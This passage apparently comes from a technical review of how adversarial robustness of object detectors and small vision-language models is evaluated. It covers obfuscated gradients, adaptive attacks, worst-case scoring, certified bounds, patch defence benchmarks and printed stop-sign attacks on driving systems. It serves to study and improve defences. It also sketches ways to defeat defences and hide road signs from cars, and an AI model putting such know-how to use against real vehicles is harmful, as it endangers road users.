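A defence can also make attacks fail without making the detector more robust. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before detection. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient that reaches the image is zero. TOG's update then changes nothing, and the mAP under attack equals the clean mAP. But the detector is still vulnerable. A value of 118 rounds to 112, and raising it by 8 makes it round to 128, so the detector's input changes by 16. To find such changes,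 an attacker can use the real rounding to compute the output but treat its slope as 1 when computing the gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this trick and others in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference, found that seven relied on hidden gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. They also list signs that a defence hides its gradients, such as a single-step attack doing more damage than a multi-step one, images made on a surrogate model doing more damage than a white-box attack, or a larger perturbation budget not making the attack more effective.

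Zhang and Wang's results pass one of these checks, because their detectors' mAP fell steadily as the budget grew from 2 to 10 levels. The mAP stayed roughly level as the number of steps increased to 20, which could mean that the attack had found the worst image it could or that it had got stuck before reaching it. Runs of a thousand steps from several starting points would help show which.

### Attacks designed for the defence

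An adaptive attack targets the particular defence under test, including any component that an ordinary attack ignores. In RobustDet, the obvious target is the discriminator. If an attacked image looks clean to it, the detector uses its filters for clean images, which may be no more robust than those of an ordinary SSD. An adaptive attack could maximise

$$L_{det}(x+\delta) - \lambda\, d\big(D(x+\delta),\ D(x)\big)$$

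where $L_{det}$ is the detection loss, $D$ is the discriminator's output, $d$ is a distance between two outputs, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attack cares about looking clean.

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* acknowledges that an attacker may target the discriminator, and it trains the discriminator to keep its outputs for clean and attacked images far apart. Without this training, mAP under PGD on the class loss falls from 41.5 to 37.3. But none of the four test attacks has a term like the second one above. Winter and colleagues report that the 2025 research on backbones found the discriminator works mainly against strong perturbations; weak ones are harder to tell from clean images.

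LipSSD relies on constrained layers instead of a discriminator. Lébé and colleagues gave nearly all of its layers, apart from the last ones that predict boxes, a Lipschitz constant of 1, so changing a layer's input by some L2 distance never changes its output by more than that distance. The design doubles the training time but does not slow the finished detector. It lowers clean mAP by 22 points on PASCAL VOC but by only 3 on the driving scenes of KITTI. On KITTI, with an L2 budget of 1, LipSSD's lowest score under six attacks was 65.3, compared with 20.9 for SSD. That budget is very small. Spread evenly over an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it changes each colour value by about 0.14 on the 0 to 255 scale.

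Lébé and colleagues tested LipSSD with six standard attacks that used its weights, but they report no adaptive attack. This gap matters less for LipSSD than for RobustDet, because LipSSD's layers keep gradients from fading on their way back to the image. A tester could still check for hidden gradients by adding random restarts, much longer runs and an attack that uses only the detector's outputs.

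Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, did test an adaptive attack. Their defence leaves the detector alone and tries to recognise attacked images. It runs a second model that outlines objects, then checks whether the two models agree. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. With $M$ matches, $N_{det}$ objects from the detector and $N_{seg}$ from the outlining model, the consistency score simplifies to

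$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}$$

The system flags an image if $C$ falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 driving images with 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16 levels. With Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which used the same type of backbone, the system flagged every attacked image according to their text and 99.9% according to their table. The attack transferred from one model to the other but produced different false objects on each, so the outputs disagreed.

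A detection rate should be reported with a false alarm rate. At 30 frames per second, a system that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames raises 18 false alarms a minute. Chen and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a random attacked image has a lower consistency score than a random clean one, and it reached 99.9% for the best pairs.

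Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack raises the losses of both models and rewards similar outputs from the two. For one pair of models, the average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 when PGD attacked only the detector, and 0.52 under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack still reduced the detector's mAP from 29.8 to 1.2. As Chen and colleagues gave more weight to similarity, the AUC fell to 0.95. They conclude that the defence remains effective.

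However, all of these attacks try to ruin the whole output, so they are easy to notice. Suppose both models find the same ten objects in a street scene and an attacker hides one pedestrian from the detector. The score is 2 × 9 / (9 + 10) = 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. If the attacker hides the pedestrian from both models, the score is 1. A vanishing attack on a single object would be a much harder test of this defence than PGD, and a suite of attacks with separate goals could easily include one.

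Chen and colleagues also put RobustDet's filters into Faster R-CNN. Its clean mAP fell from 30.2 to 19.8, and its mAP under PGD rose only from 0.18 to 6.2. They say that better training settings might improve both scores, and their budget was twice that of RobustDet's original tests. Still, the result is little evidence that RobustDet's success on SSD carries over to other detectors.

### Scoring the worst result for each image

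Each attack gives an upper limit on a detector's robustness, so the lowest score is the most informative. Averaging the scores can reverse a ranking. Lébé and colleagues applied Zhang and Wang's training to SSD and to a less tightly constrained version of LipSSD, then ran six attacks with an L2 budget of 5. The LipSSD version had the higher average mAP, 31.7 compared with 28.2. But its lowest score was 13.2, under PGD on the class loss, while SSD's was 15.1, under DAG. An attacker who has the weights would use whichever attack works best, so on this evidence SSD is slightly harder to defeat.

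Winter and colleagues' mixtures of OSFD and EBAD show a similar reversal. Averaged over all eight sets of attacked test images, the mixture with 75% OSFD scores 69.7, the equal mixture 69.1 and the mixture with 25% OSFD 68.4. Their lowest scores are in the opposite order, at 64.8, 65.2 and 65.5 respectively. These differences are small enough that another training run might change them.

The lowest score from any single attack over a whole test set still overstates a detector's robustness, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Suppose four images each show one pedestrian, and a tester runs three attacks with the same budget. If each attack hides a different pedestrian, the detector still finds three of the four under any single attack, but only one when the attacker chooses the best attack for each image.

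| Image | Vanishing | Untargeted | Mislabelling | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | found | found | missed |
| 2 | found | missed | found | missed |
| 3 | found | found | wrong label | wrong label |
| 4 | found | found | found | found |
| Share correct | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The average score across the attacks and the lowest score for any single attack are both 75%, but an attacker who picks the best attack for each image leaves only one pedestrian correctly detected.

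Croce and Hein (2020) made this kind of scoring common for classifiers with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks, including one that uses no gradients and so can still work when a defence hides them. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 points.

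The mAP is calculated by ranking boxes from the whole test set together, so it doesn't give a score for each image. A tester can instead set the confidence threshold that the system will use and count the missed objects, wrong labels and false boxes in each image. The worst result for an image has to come from a single altered version of it. If one attack hides only a pedestrian and another hides only a stop sign in the same scene, the worst result is one missed object, not two. Any attack can hide an object by accident, so the worst result for missed objects should be taken over every attack in the suite, including the fabrication attacks.

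### Checking the attacks themselves

A low-quality version of a good attack makes every defence look better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which measures this effect for image classifiers. AttackBench covers 102 attacks on nine models and gives each attack the same number of forward and backward passes through the network. It keeps the best altered image found during a run, even if later steps produce worse ones.

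For each attack, AttackBench plots the model's accuracy against the size of the perturbation. It also combines the results into one curve that shows the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each size. An attack's score depends on the area between its own curve and this combined one, and a score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result at every size. The APGD attack scored 90.9% on small images in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

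Detector suites probably have the same problem, since Nguyen and colleagues' rewritten version of TOG did far less damage than the original code. A defence tested with the rewritten version could seem robust only because the new code makes the attack weaker.

The closest equivalents for detectors do only part of what AttackBench does. Winter and colleagues run several attacks on the same detectors and measure the actual distortion, but they don't take the best result across attacks for each image or compare different versions of the same attack. DetecBench takes the lower of each detector's mAP scores under two nearly identical attacks. A detector version of AttackBench would need a separate combined curve for each attack goal, because the attack that hides the most objects may be poor at creating false ones.

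### Certified bounds

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a certain size, whatever attack produces it, can alter the output by more than a stated amount. The proof gives a lower limit on robustness, while a suite gives an upper one. If the proof covers 20 of 100 pedestrians and the best attacks within the same size limit hide 45, then between 20 and 55 are safe from attacks of that size.

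Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) introduced median smoothing for detectors in *Detection as Regression*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the detector on all of them, and takes the median of each output number. If $q_p(x)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy results fall, then for every change $\delta$ with an L2 size of at most $\epsilon$,

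$$q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)\ \le\ q_{0.5}(x+\delta)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the left edge of the box around a stop sign, and let $\epsilon$ equal $\sigma$. The two limits are then the 16th and 84th percentiles. If these lie at pixels 94 and 109, no attack of that size can move the median edge outside this range. In practice the system estimates the percentiles from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

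The guarantees cover much smaller changes than attack suites use. With a noise level of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which already makes an image very grainy, the example covers an L2 change of 0.25. TOG's budget of 8 levels allows an L2 change of up to about 22.6 in an image of 416 by 416 pixels, 90 times as much. Raising the noise enough to cover that would hide the picture. The method is also slow. Lébé and colleagues note that Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times per image, which takes 40 seconds at 20 milliseconds a run.

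Later work certifies smaller problems without random noise. Lébé and colleagues describe a 2025 method that bounds the worst possible IoU for detectors that find a single object. Another 2025 project trained and certified a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in 128-by-128-pixel crops, under an L-infinity limit. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker could reach and calculates the resulting range at each layer. For example, if a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and in a large network they can become too wide to prove anything.

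LipSSD has no certificate, although its design limits how much the class scores can change. The design does not limit changes in the box predictions, and a small change in a score can still push a box across the confidence threshold or change which box survives NMS. Lébé and colleagues consider constrained detectors like this a promising basis for future certificates.

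## Patches, printed attacks and whole systems

A printed attack puts a pattern on a road sign, a shirt or a car roof. There is no set limit on how much each pixel inside the pattern can change, but the rest of the scene stays the same. The attack is limited instead by the patch's size and position and by the colours a printer can reproduce. In the camera image, the patch also shrinks with distance, narrows at steep viewing angles and changes colour with the light. A patch that fills 30 by 30 pixels at 10 metres fills only 10 by 10 at 30 metres.

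The attacker also has to choose a pattern before the camera takes the picture. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a defence for detectors that find cars in aerial images, treats printed patches as a weaker threat than the usual white-box attack for this reason, and because the attacker controls only a small part of the image.

Patch tests also need their own control, because even a blank sheet of paper can hide part of a person. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested plain grey patches on COCO images. They lowered YOLOv10's AP for people from 59 to 52, so only a drop below 52 can be attributed to an adversarial pattern.

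The early patches differed in their goals. DPatch (2018) made a detector report the patch itself and miss the real objects, which combines fabrication with vanishing. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented a pure vanishing attack, a patch that hides the person carrying it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six attacks with printed road signs that worked outdoors. The first, from 2017, only hid signs, while RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022) could also make a detector report a sign that wasn't there.

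### Eleven defences under one protocol

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They made 94 patches using 13 attacks on 11 detectors, giving each attack full access to the detector it targeted. They pasted the patches onto people in photographs to produce 94,000 images, then tested 11 defences, most of which try to find the patch and remove it before detection.

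The patches cut the AP for people to 30.7 on average. YOLOv7 had the highest AP under attack, at 65.1, and a version of DETR had the lowest, at 4.6. The table shows how much performance some defences recovered against vanishing attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | looks for areas unlike clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | outlines the patch with a large segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 |
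| NAPGuard | runs a detector trained to find patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | smooths areas with abrupt changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | outlines the patch with a small network | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Zmask | looks for unusually strong internal activations | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The top three have almost the same mean, but their worst results differ by up to 15 points. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for use in a car.

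How accurately a defence outlines the patch is a poor guide to how many people the detector finds afterwards, although some earlier papers judged defences this way. On the patch of Thys and colleagues, NAPGuard's outline has an IoU of 65% with the true patch and NutNet's only 21%, yet the AP after defence is nearly the same, at 74.4 with NAPGuard and 72.3 with NutNet.

Zheng and colleagues also report that patches resembling natural pictures, such as a dog, get past the defences. Most defences add little to the AP on these images, but the patches also lower it less to begin with. Without any defence, the AP was 73.5 and 71.2 under two such attacks, compared with 34 to 44 under three attacks with abstract patterns. For five of the six defences compared, the AP after defence was higher on both natural-looking patches than on any abstract one. A natural-looking patch may well fool a human guard,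 but these results don't show that it is a greater threat to a defended detector than an abstract one.

In the adaptive tests, PAD held up well and SAC failed easily. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. They attribute the resistance of another defence, DIFFender, to its randomness. Both properties hide gradients, and Athalye and colleagues found that attackers can often get around this. PAD therefore needs to be tested with an attack that doesn't rely on its gradients.

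Two of the 11 defences come with certificates, which hold for any patch within their assumptions about size and number. On YOLOv3 with one patch per person, these two defences reached APs of 68.5 and 69.2. NutNet reached 87.4, but that score holds only for the attack the testers ran.

Retraining three defences on the new images, which cover a wider range of patches, raised their AP by an average of 15.1 points across seven attacks, including two that were not in the training set. The gains on those two varied widely. Against one of them, a clothing pattern, SAC's AP rose from 4.2 to 71.3, while that of another defence, Adyolo, rose only from 18.3 to 22.4.

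Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in five levels of light. As distance increased, the attacks weakened and AP without a defence rose from about 60 to 85. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead. PAD did worse than several other defences because it misidentified people as patches and removed them. The test had only 540 frames, or 18 per patch, so it gives little detail on any one combination of distance, angle and light.

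### The same street for every attack

Another problem with outdoor tests is that the sun moves between attacks. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using CARLA, a driving simulator, to repeat a scene with identical weather, light and camera position, changing only the surface of the car or the clothes of the pedestrian. Ten weather conditions, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations give 2,400 views of each object. The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations.

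The benchmark's main score is recall, and an attack's success rate is the relative drop in recall. If recall falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the success rate is 33%. Recall suits vanishing attacks but doesn't count false boxes, so the benchmark would not register a successful fabrication attack.

Attacks on cars lowered the average recall of some detectors by as much as 50%, while attacks on pedestrians lowered it by less than 20%. The best car attack, ACTIVE, exceeded 70%, and some other car attacks stayed below 20%. Lian and colleagues think car attacks did better because the stronger ones account for the object's three-dimensional shape, whereas most pedestrian attacks are flat patches that work only from certain angles. The strongest pedestrian attack, a repeating texture, fits this explanation.

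The YOLO models, EfficientNet and RTMDet were among the hardest detectors to fool, and high accuracy on clean images was not associated with robustness. But this ranking mostly reflects how well attacks transfer between models. Lian and colleagues used patterns that other researchers had made for other, often older, detectors, and some that had been made to attack depth-estimation models. A new detector can therefore do well just because it differs from the models the attackers used. Zheng and colleagues made a patch for each detector, so their results are a better measure of robustness against an attacker who has the weights.

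### How a threshold reverses a ranking

Vision-language models are now an alternative to detectors. They take an image and a written request such as "locate the person" and write out the coordinates of a box. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compares five small models of this kind with six detectors. Three of the detectors have a fixed list of classes, and the other three are open-vocabulary, which means they look for whatever object the user names.

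They trained a patch for each model to stop it from reporting a person, then pasted the patch digitally, without printing it, onto people in 331 test images with one person each. They counted only the images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. Replacing the grey patch with the trained one made the detectors miss the person in 18% to 78% of those images, and the vision-language models in 9% to 58%.

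These figures depend on the confidence threshold. The main comparison used 0.5 for the detectors with fixed classes and 0.3 for the open-vocabulary ones. The table shows the percentage attack success rate on the open-vocabulary detectors at other thresholds.

| Confidence threshold | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
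| 0.4 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

With the same patches and weights, YOLO-World is the most vulnerable of the three at a threshold of 0.1 but the least vulnerable, by more than 50 points, at 0.4. The patches apparently push most people's scores on the two versions of Grounding DINO down to between 0.1 and 0.4, so those people count as detected at the lower threshold but missed at the higher one.

The comparison with vision-language models also depends on Grounding DINO's confidence threshold, because those models give no confidence score and have no threshold to set. At 0.3, GDINO-Tiny is more vulnerable than all five vision-language models, but at 0.1, both versions of Grounding DINO are more robust than all five.

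A low threshold lets through more false boxes, but Liang and colleagues don't penalise them. They count a person as found if any reported box fits, so a detector that filled the image with boxes would look very robust. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same number of false boxes on clean images, and then measure attack success.

The wording of the request has a similar effect on vision-language models. MiniCPM-V 4.6 was the most robust model in the main comparison, with an attack success rate of 9.2%. The rate rose to 42.7% with the same patch when the request began with "Identify the person" instead of "Locate the person". Rewording the request lowered the rate for LFM2.5-VL-3B from 14.3% to 1.3%.

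The models also failed in different ways. Two vision-language models begin their answer with a special marker that opens a box, and in nearly all their failures, the patch suppressed this marker and the model gave no box. Three others write coordinates as ordinary text, and under attack they still gave a box, but often in the wrong place. Qwen3-VL-2B always gave a box, and the attack succeeded in 20.1% of cases when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.5, and in 95.6% when it needed 0.9. All the patches were designed to suppress the box, so the low success rates on these three models may be due more to the choice of attack than to the models' robustness. A patch designed to move the box could succeed more often.

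A misplaced box is harder for the rest of the system to catch than a missing one, because it looks like a normal detection. On 999 street images from Waymo's cars, attack success on InternVL3-2B fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but misplaced boxes rose from 1.0% to 29.5%.

### Repeated rounds of patch training

All of these patches target a detector that has never trained on patches. Bayer and colleagues had attacker and defender take turns. They made a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector on images with that patch, made a new patch against the hardened detector, and repeated the process for several rounds. In some runs the detector trained only on the newest patches, and in others on all patches so far.

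Hardened detectors withstood the first patch better than the original detector did. Later patches, made against hardened detectors, did more damage on average than the first, and training never fully restored the AP to its level with plain grey patches. Detectors trained only on the newest patches also tended to lose some resistance to earlier ones. With three new patches per round, for example, the detector hardened in one round resisted that round's patches better than the next round's detector did. Keeping the old patches in the training set fixed this.

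Bayer and colleagues also tried the patches on 21 other YOLO models, none of them hardened. They conclude that later patches transfer better than first-round ones, but this depends on how the detector was trained. When it kept training on all earlier patches, transfer improved unevenly over the rounds. When it trained only on the newest, transfer improved in the second round and then declined. Each patch took about three and a half hours to make, which limited the number of rounds, and the results don't show whether the attack or the defence eventually wins. But they show that a defence tested only with patches made for the undefended detector will look stronger than it is.

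### From missed frames to a missed stop sign

A self-driving car's tracker starts to follow an object only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in several in a row. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, uses four frames to start and six to drop. If an attack hides a stop sign in 60% of frames, independently of one another, the chance that it hides the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If it hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance is about 53%.

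In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how printed attacks on stop signs affect a whole driving system. They filmed attacked signs at distances from 45 to 4 metres and recorded how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road. Then they fed these rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and speed control. The attacks had hidden the sign in up to 71.2% of frames, but they never caused the car to run a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

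Part of the explanation is that the 71.2% is misleading. It is an average over nine stretches of road for the RP2 attack on YOLOv2. In the five farthest stretches, YOLOv2 couldn't detect a clean sign either. The average over the other four is 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

The rest has to do with braking distance. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop. At distances of 15 to 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected a sign attacked with SIB in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker did not lose it.

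Wang, Luo and colleagues then made new patches, called SysAdv, designed for the distances where missing a sign matters. With these patches, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. On YOLOv5, the share of frames in which the patch hid the sign rose from 41.0% to 62.3%. Violations at 35 miles per hour rose from none to all ten runs, a jump that would have been hard to predict from the per-frame rate.

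The earlier result of zero violations does not hold for every car. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour, while one that brakes at 3.4 needs 36. The car with gentler braking has to detect the sign from farther away, where the patch works better. With gentle braking, the original FTE patch caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. For pedestrians, even an existing T-shirt patch led to collisions in 47% of runs, and the SysAdv version did so in 82%.

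The simulation also drops detections at random, at the rate measured for each stretch. On a real road, a patch that fools the detector in one frame probably fools it in the next, because the view hardly changes. Misses would then come in longer runs than in the simulation, so a tracker might lose the sign more often.

A tracker can also help to detect an attack. An object usually shrinks or slides out of view before it disappears, but one hidden by an attack can vanish abruptly. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) switches on a defence when an object vanishes abruptly for more than three frames. The defence runs up to ten randomly varied versions of the detector. On a small onboard computer, the system processes 68.7 frames per second with no attack and an average of 13.9 under attack. In outdoor tests, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames. The defence switches on only after a tracked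 object is lost, so it stays off if a patch hides a sign from the moment the sign comes into view.

### Printed signs and commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested printed signs on four car models from 2023 or 2024 on sale in the United States. They used the attacks RP2, SIB and FTE, each computed on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, against the cars' recognition of stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs. The tests covered 30 combinations, with three drives each. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

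Only two combinations worked, both on the stop-sign display of the same car, and both worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. Three drives per combination are too few to judge any single combination, since an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. Taken together, though, 84 failures in 90 drives are strong evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to commercial systems under the test conditions.

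Wang, Xie and colleagues think memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker typically drops a missing object within three seconds, but these cars keep the sign in memory until they have passed its position.

This makes hiding a sign much harder and faking one much easier. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate the two success rates as

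$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

where SysHA is for hiding and SysAA for faking. The road along which the detector can see the sign has length $d$ and consists of $n$ stretches, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack succeeds. The car drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. With five chances and an attack that works in half of all frames, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

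For white-box attacks, the formula lowers FTE's hiding rate from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. These estimates may be too low, because multiplying the rates treats a patch's success in each part of the approach as independent. If a patch works along the whole approach or not at all, a hiding rate of 50% stays at 50%.

However, memory doesn't explain the pattern of results across the cars. All six stop-sign attacks failed on the one car that didn't remember stop signs, and the two successes were on a car that did. The attacks' poor transfer to unfamiliar models probably matters at least as much as memory.

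The cars drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, which also made the attacks less likely to succeed. At that speed, a sign visible from 50 metres stayed in view for about 22 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 miles per hour. If a car needs one second to store a sign and the attack works in 90% of frames, the formula gives a hiding rate of 9% at 5 miles per hour and 71% at 35. The failures in the car park therefore don't show that the same signs would fail in traffic.

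Memory changes which attack in a suite most deserves a tester's attention. Frame by frame, SIB hides signs more reliably than it fakes them. When the formula accounts for memory, faking succeeds more often than hiding, at 87.6% versus 45.1% in the white-box setting and 64.2% versus 12.4% on models the attack was not computed on.
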